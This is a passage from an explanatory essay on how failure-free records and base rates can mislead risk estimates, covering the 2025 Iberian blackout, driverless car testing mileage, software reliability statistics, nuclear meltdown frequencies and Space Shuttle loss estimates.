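The grid lost more than 2,500 MW of generation, roughly a tenth of Spanish demand, in about 78 seconds. Continental Europe's grid holds reserves for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone should have been manageable. Automatic defences started to disconnect customers, as designed, but could not stop the cascade. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but it doesn't bring down high voltage. It usually raises the voltage further, because lines carrying less power produce more reactive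 power.

An expert panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators concluded that the Iberian blackout resulted from "a combination of many interacting factors" (ENTSO-E, 2026). PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts at least 15, including the oscillations, weak voltage control and uneven rules about how plants should regulate voltage.

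*Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) summarises the view of the power engineer Janusz Bialek that the oscillations did not cause the blackout. He attributes it to a rising voltage that operators did not control well enough. The two accounts are compatible if the oscillations mattered mainly through the steps that operators took against them. Bialek also found that too few conventional plants were running, that some of them did not control voltage as planned, and that some protective devices tripped at too low a voltage. Those devices were meant to protect individual plants, but they were set too cautiously and disconnected plants that the grid needed.

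Blame for the blackout is still unsettled. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the president of the large utilities' association accused the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, of running the system that day with the least conventional generation of the year. Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing. Both have an interest in who is blamed, since the association's members own many of the conventional plants whose performance Bialek criticises, and Red Eléctrica had a seat on the panel.

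### What the simple models leave out

The ten-line model shows why each failure in the Spanish cascade led to more, but it doesn't track voltage, which is what made Spain's plants disconnect. Lines in the model fail because they carry too much power. An engineer who checked only the load on each Spanish line would have found nothing alarming.

When a power line fails, the remaining lines do not share its load equally. Current divides among all the available paths according to their electrical resistance and related properties, so the next line to overload may be far from the first. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared models based only on how a grid is connected with models that follow the physics of power flow. They concluded that models based only on connections can be misleading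 about which parts of a grid matter most.

A line's capacity can also change. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' investigation found that three major lines in Ohio had failed while carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their rated loads, because they sagged into trees that the utility had not trimmed. These failures took more than half an hour, and operators could have reduced the load if a software fault had not disabled their alarms. The cascade later moved too fast for anyone to intervene. A grid can be loosely coupled early in a cascade and tightly coupled at the end, whereas failures in the ten-line model always spread at the same speed.

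Branching models usually treat *r* as constant, but the electrical engineer Ian Dobson found in records of American line outages that failures became more likely to spread as a cascade went on. Estimating *r* from the first steps of small cascades would therefore give too low a value for large ones.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence*, combined power flow with a communication network that helps operators control the grid. In some of their simulations, stronger links between the two networks made blackouts smaller, the opposite of what Buldyrev's less realistic model suggests. Operators with good information can reduce load before lines trip, which Buldyrev's model leaves out.

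These objections mostly concern where a cascade will go and how large it will be. They don't cast doubt on abrupt collapse itself, which keeps happening in blackouts. But a threshold from one of the simple models shouldn't be applied to a particular grid.

### Whether a collapse gives warning

As a system gradually approaches its threshold, it may recover more slowly from small disturbances. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed this idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. If small random disturbances arrive every minute, and a fraction *a* of each remains one minute later, the variance of the system's fluctuations is 1 / (1 − *a*²) times that of a single disturbance. That factor is 1.3 when *a* is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.99. An observer could therefore see larger and longer swings without knowing what was wrong.

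Experiments have detected warning signals in living systems before they collapse or change. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) pushed laboratory populations of yeast towards collapse and saw their fluctuations become larger and slower before they collapsed. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to one lake and compared it with an undisturbed lake. They detected warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

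The evidence is thinner for power grids. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) found signs of slower recovery in measurements taken before a blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996. They chose that day because a blackout followed, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that choosing cases this way can mislead. They simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold, and the few that collapsed by chance tended to show the supposed warning signs, because the random disturbances that caused the collapse looked like slow recovery. A fair test would count how often the same signs appear on days without a blackout.

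Some collapses should give no such signal even in principle. The ten lines at 91 units are perfectly steady until one trips. Littlewood and Strigini note that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some stress that engineers could measure. The AT&T failure fits this description because the timing of a few messages triggered it on a day of light traffic. Microsoft's defect did respond to load, but for more than three months the load stayed too low for it to matter.

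Spain had some warnings. The voltage had become more variable from about 9 a.m., and the utilities' association says that the grid's poor voltage control had caused several alerts before that day. But by 12:32, about a minute before the collapse, the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, so an operator watching for larger swings would have seen the grid calming down.

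Lamanna told colleagues at Microsoft that the failed component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to a memo quoted by IBTimes UK. As with drift, a record like that would be a useful warning only if components that had one collapsed more often than others.

Grid operators have a more direct method than watching for symptoms. They regularly calculate what would happen if any one major line or plant failed. Ten lines at 91 units would fail this test. But the method covers only the effects included in the calculation. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), the standard real-time checks cover power flows and voltages on the main transmission network after a failure, but not the voltages at which protective devices inside wind and solar plants will disconnect the plants. A grid could pass all of these checks even if a single disconnection would start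 a cascade like Spain's.

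## What a record without failures can show

Grid operators can calculate what happens if one line fails, but nobody can calculate the effect of an unknown defect. To judge the risk from unknown defects, people usually rely on a failure-free record, a period of operation or testing in which nobody saw the failure of interest. Such a record can be weak evidence of safety, as it was for the plant with three unreliable safeguards. If the risk stays constant, statistics can be used to calculate how weak the evidence is. The risk may not stay constant in systems that drift or change, but assuming that it does gives the simplest calculation.

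### The rule of three

Suppose a system faces *n* trials, such as flights or demands on a safeguard, and fails on each with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that would make a clean record a 1-in-20 event, set this equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, one can rule out failure rates above 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and after 1,000, rates above 0.3 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

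In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applies the rule to industrial software. To show that a program fails less than once in 10 million hours, an engineer needs 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. The two are easy to confuse, and even Ladkin describes a 95 per cent confidence level as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the two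 kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people make decisions with both.

The rule also requires that every failure was noticed and that the trials are independent. Ladkin considers a client who wants to run safety software on an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, three times as many as the rule demands. The calculation treats every moment of running alike, but an operating system already on the path to a crash will fail within microseconds, while one that has just started up almost certainly won't. The client could instead count each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial. But each run is a long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred twice, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that future runs will resemble past ones. Ladkin considers the exercise close to infeasible for operating systems. He is more hopeful about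 simple protection systems in nuclear plants, which return to the same starting state after each use.

### How far a driverless fleet must drive

The best-known application of the rule is to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death.

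*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, concluded that test-driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe, because existing fleets would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles. The most any developer had driven by then was about 1.3 million miles, enough to rule out only death rates more than 200 times that of human drivers. Showing that a fleet was 20 per cent better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, and even a fleet that good would be involved in about 43 deaths over that distance.

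Some engineers have suspected that RAND chose its numbers to fit its conclusion. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist based in Britain, replied on a mailing list that the conclusion is right whatever the motive (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). If the car and the way people use it stay the same, and the only evidence is distance driven without an accident, it takes a long time to show that the car is safe.

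By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If none of their crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. That would suggest the cars are probably no worse than human drivers, but it would not show that they are safer.

Each death would raise the bound, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two. The bound would then be about 1.7 or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison must also count deaths the same way for human drivers and the fleet. The human figure includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fleet's count should include deaths from crashes in which another driver hit one of its cars.

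Less serious crashes give much firmer results because there are more of them. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in five metropolitan areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although Waymo did the analysis and chose the human benchmark. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Using these figures to estimate deaths alone means assuming that software that avoids common crashes also avoids the rare fatal ones. That is plausible, but a few hundred million miles is too little driving to confirm it.

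### Two plants with the same record

The rule of three leaves out what people already believed about a system. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, includes those beliefs.

Suppose an inspector knows that a plant is either perfectly safe or has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, and considers the two equally likely. The plant then runs for 20 years without a disaster. A safe plant would certainly have done so, and a dangerous one would have done so with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The chance that the plant is dangerous is now:

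0.5 × 0.82 / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

After 20 years without a disaster, the inspector's estimate of the chance that the plant is dangerous has fallen only from 50 per cent to 45 per cent, and the estimated chance of a disaster in the next year from 0.5 per cent to 0.45 per cent. It takes 300 years without a disaster to bring the chance that the plant is dangerous down to about 5 per cent. The table adds two inspectors who started with different opinions.

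| Clean years | Inspector who starts at 10% | Inspector who starts at 50% | Inspector who starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 100 | 4% | 27% | 77% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 5% | 31% |

A record helps tell the two plants apart only if it is more likely at one than at the other, and 20 years without a disaster is almost as likely at the dangerous plant as at the safe one. A single disaster would settle the question, but even over 100 years, long enough to expect one at the dangerous plant, there is a 37 per cent chance that none happens. Fifteen plants could build up 300 plant-years of evidence in two decades, but only if they were identical.

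### A billion clean hours

Real systems can have any failure rate, so Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an observer who starts with no opinion about which rate is right. They represented this ignorance by giving every rate λ equal weight. After a clean time *t*₀, each rate's weight shrinks to e^(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time *t* over these weights gives:

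(1 / (*t*₀ + *t*)) / (1 / *t*₀) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If its record is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To be 95 per cent sure that it will get through the next year, an observer needs to have seen 19 years without a failure.

American regulators ask that the most critical equipment in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the formula, the equipment must first run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of lasting another billion, which would take 114,000 years on one machine.

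Littlewood and Strigini concede that the assumption of total ignorance is unrealistic, because it gives equal weight to every failure rate, however high, even one failure per second. They therefore also consider an observer who has prior beliefs about the failure rate. This observer wants a 50 per cent chance that the equipment will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe before the test that the chance is 46 per cent, and a failure-free test adds only four percentage points.

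A good record for the methods used to build the software gives only limited assurance about the next product. If a company's methods have produced ultra-reliable software *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next product falls short. The formula also assumes that all eleven projects are alike.

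Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also said that, contrary to a common reading of their work, they had never set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

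### Why debugging gets slower

Testing also improves reliability, because engineers fix the faults it finds, but the gains can shrink as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and a statistical model put the average wait for the next failure at 289. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the average wait was 1,054, so nearly 12 times as much testing had increased the wait less than fourfold.

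Faults differ in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data on some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Suppose a program contains 100 faults of this kind. Together they cause an error about once every 50 years, so a tester with one machine would wait that long on average to find one. Fixing it would cut the failure rate by 1 per cent. With 10,000 copies in use, each fault would appear about twice a year, and users would encounter them long before a testing laboratory did.

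Fixing a fault can introduce a new one that is worse. The only way to be sure from experience that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for another long period. Evidence suggests that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, because the next fix is as likely to make things worse as better.

### Software that may have no faults

These calculations treat every program as having some failure rate above zero. A short, simple program might have no faults at all, and then it will never fail through a software fault however long it runs. The probability of this, which researchers call the probability of perfection, changes the arithmetic. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula for the effect. If *F* is the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* is its failure rate per demand when it isn't,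 then:

chance of surviving *n* demands = *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first doesn't. If *q* is one in 1,000, a program that certainly has a fault has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 demands. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the program has no fault, its chance of surviving is about 90 per cent, whether it faces 10,000 demands or 10 million.

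Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation regulators can reasonably approve software based on reviews and documents. These don't provide a failure rate, but they give grounds for believing that the software has no serious faults.

Any number for *F* is hard to justify. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. They also suggest counting how many approved programs have never failed in service, and they admit that both methods have weaknesses. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Even a correct proof covers only a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

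A clean record also cannot show whether a program is free of faults or has one left that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average. The difference hardly matters for a machine that will be scrapped after 30 years, but it matters a good deal for software that runs on a million machines.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

To apply Bayes' rule in full, an assessor needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone knows that much, so people choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions they can't defend. The choice of curve makes little difference when the data include many failures, but it can determine the result when there are none.

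Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and others introduced in 2011, requires much less of the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all the probability curves consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system.

Zhao and colleagues applied a version of this to RAND's problem. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable curve puts the 90 per cent on a car exactly 100 times safer, and the other 10 per cent on a car just slightly worse than a human driver, which is the bad car that is hardest to expose. The odds are 9 to 1 in the good car's favour, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. So the clean record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. The distance needed is:

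ln(19/9) / (human death rate − target death rate) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10 per cent sure has to raise the odds 171-fold, from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles. Waymo's mileage at the end of June 2026 was well past a quarter of RAND's figure and well short of 476 million, again supposing that it included no deaths.

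The more confident assessor needs fewer miles only because of the starting belief. That assessor was already 90 per cent sure of something much stronger than the claim, and 69 million miles of driving raised the confidence to 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could rest on a simple backup system that stops the car, because engineers can check such a system by conventional methods. Nobody can yet check the machine-learned software that drives the car in the same way. Zhao and colleagues say that finding grounds for beliefs strong enough to meet the safety levels people now want is an unsolved problem.

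However far a car drives without failure, the method cannot support a claim better than the assessor's original target, because the stated beliefs don't distinguish a car that meets the target from one that beats it. A failure also sharply increases the mileage the method requires. To claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that gives all rates equal weight requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90 per cent starting belief.

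### Deployment in stages

An airliner type may make 100 million flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights before approval. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a longer forecast for a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

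The table compares two forecasts for software that has completed 1,000 flights without failing. The middle column uses the no-opinion formula. The last column follows the approach of Rushby and colleagues. It assumes a 90 per cent chance that the software is fault-free and, if there is a fault, the failure rate that gives the worst forecast.

| Further flights | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Chance of no failure, if 90% likely to be fault-free |
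|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | At least 97% |
| 9,000 | 10% | At least 93% |
| 99,000 | 1% | At least 90% |

If each forecast extends no further ahead than the length of the existing record, the risk of failure at each stage stays below 3 per cent. The stages limit how many aircraft are flying when a fault appears, but they don't remove the original 10 per cent chance that the software has one. Staging barely works for an observer with no prior opinion, because for them the record has only a 50 per cent chance of doubling without a failure at each stage.

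Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose something similar for driverless cars. A developer would show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, admit that the real risk might be higher, and use experience on the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. This is more candid than claiming proof that nobody has, but it relies on learning from tolerable events, such as minor crashes and near misses. If a disaster has no milder version, the developer gets no feedback until it happens. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that deploying a system before anyone can verify its safety is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers shouldn't stretch the evidence to make it look like a technical one.

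### Cautious assumptions that turn out optimistic

It is hard to make a safe assumption about a failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that the worst-case assumption for one question may be optimistic for another. When testing whether a car is worse than a human driver, the hardest case to detect is a car that is only slightly worse. But assuming the car is only slightly worse is too optimistic when estimating how many deaths to expect, because it might be much worse.

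Assuming that trials are independent can also be too optimistic. A car that meets good weather on one mile will probably meet it on the next, so its failures may come in clusters with long quiet stretches between them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to assessors who have some doubt about independence. They found that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, more testing without failure eventually lowers confidence in the system, because a very long run without failures begins to look like evidence that the tests are all sampling the same quiet stretch. This is a worst case that a sceptic could consistently believe, and it doesn't show how often real tests are like that.

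The most recent warning is about records that count failures without describing them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car's planned move. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by missing a real one. The assessor in the paper is 90 per cent sure that the monitor meets its target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions.

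As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor needs the same number of clean decisions at either level of detail. After one failure, the numbers differ greatly. In one of their cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a mistake. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion further clean decisions to regain the earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that a mistake occurred.

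This is because a good monitor might be one that almost never misses a danger and fails only through false alarms. Such a monitor fits a log that records "one failure" reasonably well, but it would hardly ever produce a log that records "one missed danger", so the second log points strongly to a bad monitor. The gap between the two cases depends on the assessor believing that neither kind of mistake can be rarer than one in a thousand trillion decisions. Without that assumption, no amount of clean operation restores the lost confidence.

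These are worst cases with illustrative numbers. But the assessor with the vague log used the conservative method correctly and was still more confident than the details would justify, because the method guarantees caution only about the evidence entered into it. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of mistakes that could have produced the count, then using the lowest. Two unexplained failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each, so the assessor would do three calculations.

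## When the past record is a poor guide

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but systems wear out, their owners modify them, and the worst failures may be missing from the record. A base rate, or how often an event occurs in a class of cases, can therefore mislead people even if they have counted every recorded case correctly.

### A system that has changed

Suppose an industry runs 100 plants for 30 years and has five accidents in the first decade and one in each of the next two. The average is seven accidents in 3,000 plant-years, or about one in 430. But the plants have improved, and the rate over the last 20 years was one in 1,000, so the average is more than twice today's risk. If the accidents had come in the opposite order because the plants were wearing out, the rate in the last decade would be one in 200, and the average would be less than half the current risk.

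Nuclear power has followed the first pattern, at least for a time. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each. Accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s, and their rate dropped sharply after Chernobyl. An average that starts in 1970 includes the bad early years, so it overstates the recent rate, which they estimated at one such accident in 330 to 500 reactor-years.

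Some of the improvement has known causes. The 1957 accident at Windscale, in England, helped establish the principle of using several barriers to prevent radioactive releases, and Three Mile Island led to full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Some nuclear experts conclude that statistics are useless here, because each accident changes the reactors and the next one happens in a different system. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' customers also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in losses.

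The past record is a better guide to the risk of car crashes than of meltdowns, because there are so many more crashes. Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked only at core melts and found little or no learning over time, depending on the list of accidents used. With so few events, a real improvement could easily go undetected. Recent years include hardly any accidents, and going back further adds accidents at reactors unlike today's.

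### How often reactors melt down

The estimated risk of a nuclear meltdown can change a thousandfold depending on the reference class, the set of cases an analyst treats as comparable. Regulators and manufacturers mostly use probabilistic risk assessment instead of counting meltdowns. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results.

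Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such calculations with the eight commercial reactors that had suffered a significant meltdown by the end of 2012. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, defended the calculations on behalf of the NRC. The table also includes a later count from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

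| Basis of the estimate | Accidents counted | Reactor-years per damaged core or accident |
|---|---|---|
| Raju, world's commercial reactors | 8 | 1,906 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 2,541 |
| Visualizing Energy, to the end of 2021, Fukushima counted once | 10 | 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting, core melts | | 3,704 |
| Siu and colleagues, American reactors only | 1 | 3,840 |
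| Calculations for 61 American reactors | None | 10,000 to 250,000, median 20,000 |
| Companies' calculations for three new designs | None | 1.4 million, 2 million and 10 million |

If the true rate were one in 10 million, the world's reactors should have had about 0.0015 meltdowns by the end of 2012. Raju calculates that, even counting Fukushima as a single meltdown, the probability of a rate that low is about 4 in a trillion trillion. He reports that allowing for large safety improvements over the years barely changes this conclusion.

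He blames the practice of multiplying small probabilities. In 1966 General Electric reasoned that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, because a catastrophe required three subsystems to fail and each failed once in 100 years. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

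Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as if they shared the same design and operating conditions. Calculated risks differ more than tenfold even among American plants, and owners have made many improvements since the early accidents. NRC staff rejected a global estimate for the same reasons when reviewing Davis-Besse's application for licence renewal. Siu and colleagues were defending their own agency's methods, but their objection is sound.

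None of the eight meltdowns happened at any of the three new designs, so a manufacturer could accept Raju's figures and still claim that its reactor is safer. But the reactor would have to be about 700 to 5,000 times safer than earlier ones, and nobody can check that against experience.

The calculations for existing American plants are far more modest, and the American record is consistent with them but too short to show whether they are right. At the median calculated rate of one damaged core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years was about 17 per cent. Siu and colleagues' statistical estimate from the American record alone ranges from about one per 100,000 reactor-years to one per 1,250, which includes the median calculated rate.

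Calculating an accident's probability still requires a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Siu and colleagues say that components can be treated as roughly exchangeable, so analysts can pool the records of many pumps and valves and get far more data than meltdowns provide. They then need a model of how the parts fail together. The uncertainty ranges usually published with these calculations leave out errors in the model itself, such as an overlooked shared cause of failure. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concluded that the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion had been underestimated about a hundredfold.

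The right reference class depends on the decision. Someone forecasting the next meltdown anywhere in the world should start from the global count and probably lower the rate somewhat, since reactors ran for about 3,800 reactor-years from 2013 to 2021 without another. At one meltdown in 1,906 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one was about one in seven. The global count doesn't help an engineer decide which pump to replace at one plant.

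### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's engineers and managers similarly disagreed about the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, that estimates ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

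The Shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last launch. Managers put the risk of a loss at one in 100,000 flights, which would have made such a record almost certain. But even at a risk of one in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent, so the record gave managers little reason to prefer their estimate. By the rule of three, they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support it.

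Challenger was lost on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. Two losses in 113 flights is slightly worse than the engineers' figure. Under the managers' figure, the chance of losing even one shuttle in that many flights was about 1 in 900. No plausible choice of which flights to count would explain the managers' error.

### Losses that an average misses

Counting accidents gives each one the same weight, whatever its size. When a few enormous losses make up much of the total, the losses have a heavy tail, and an average from a short record is usually too low.

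Suppose a plant loses $1 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a disaster year, and one year in 100 is a disaster year. The expected annual loss is 0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $1,000 million, or about $11 million. A manager with 20 years of accounts would see one of these results:

| Disasters in 20 years | Chance | Average annual loss in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | $1 million |
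| One | 16.5% | $51 million |
| Two or more | 1.7% | At least $101 million |

More than four in five managers would underestimate the loss by a factor of eleven, and the rest would overestimate it by a factor of four or more. The estimates would be right on average across thousands of such plants, but each manager has only one plant's accounts. More data from ordinary years would not help much, because the missing information is about disasters.

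Wheatley and colleagues attribute nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 nuclear accidents to Fukushima alone. The day before the Fukushima accident, the total damage was at most about two-fifths of the later figure.

They found that the costs of accidents after 1980 fit a Pareto distribution, in which the share of accidents costing at least *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −0.55. Of the accidents that cost at least $20 million, about 28 per cent should cost $200 million or more, 8 per cent $2 billion or more, and 2 per cent $20 billion or more. The largest accidents account for most of the expected loss, because accidents become only about 3.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost.

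Taken literally, this distribution has an infinite average. The real average is finite because there is a limit to what an accident can destroy, but it depends heavily on how bad the worst accident could be, which past accidents do not show.

The median cost of nuclear accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, although the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better control may prevent small accidents while making extreme ones more frequent or larger, much as well-placed firebreaks do in Carlson and Doyle's model. But they also think that operators reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if reactors were no safer.

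### Cases that never enter the record

A reference class can also be wrong because some of its members are missing. Perrow complains that nobody investigates plants that had the same faults but no accident. *Accidents, Normal* adds that investigators may therefore overlook a further condition that only the wrecked plant had. For example, 200 plants might have conditions A and B, and the only four to have accidents might also have C. Investigators who look only at the wrecked plants will find A and B every time, although only 2 per cent of the plants with A and B had an accident.

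Extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors therefore underestimate the dangers that could have killed them, an effect called the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of a giant asteroid impact, and intelligent life survives one impact in ten. About 500 planets escape, and about 50 of the 500 that are hit still have inhabitants. Only about 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, have an impact in their history, so survivors who relied on the histories of inhabited planets would estimate the danger at 9 per cent instead of 50.

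Critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas deny that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record. One argument is that survival is itself evidence of safety. If the example also includes 1,000 planets that no asteroid can reach, all of them have inhabitants and clean histories, compared with 500 of the dangerous planets. An inhabitant who could be on any of these 1,500 planets should use an ordinary Bayesian calculation, which puts the chance of being on a dangerous one at a third.

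Someone who thinks survival tells us nothing would compare only inhabited planets. All the safe ones and 91 per cent of the dangerous ones have clean histories, so a clean history is weak evidence and lowers the chance of being on a dangerous planet only from 50 to 48 per cent. We can't settle which comparison is right by arithmetic, but an outsider who picked one of the 2,000 planets at random and found people with a clean history would also put the chance of danger at a third. Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that the outsider could have picked a dead planet, whereas an inhabitant could not have found themselves on one.

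This dispute matters little for reactors or airliners, since other people survive to count the accidents. But an accident can destroy the evidence of its cause. When a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over water in 1954, investigators could not work out that its square windows concentrated stress at the corners. The authorities stopped the flights and recovered the wreckage only after a second Comet was lost the same way within four months.

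### When the theory is wrong

Aircraft engineers had studied metal fatigue for decades after the Comet accidents. Yet on 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost 18 feet of its fuselage at an altitude of 24,000 feet on a short trip between Hawaiian islands. One flight attendant fell to her death and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

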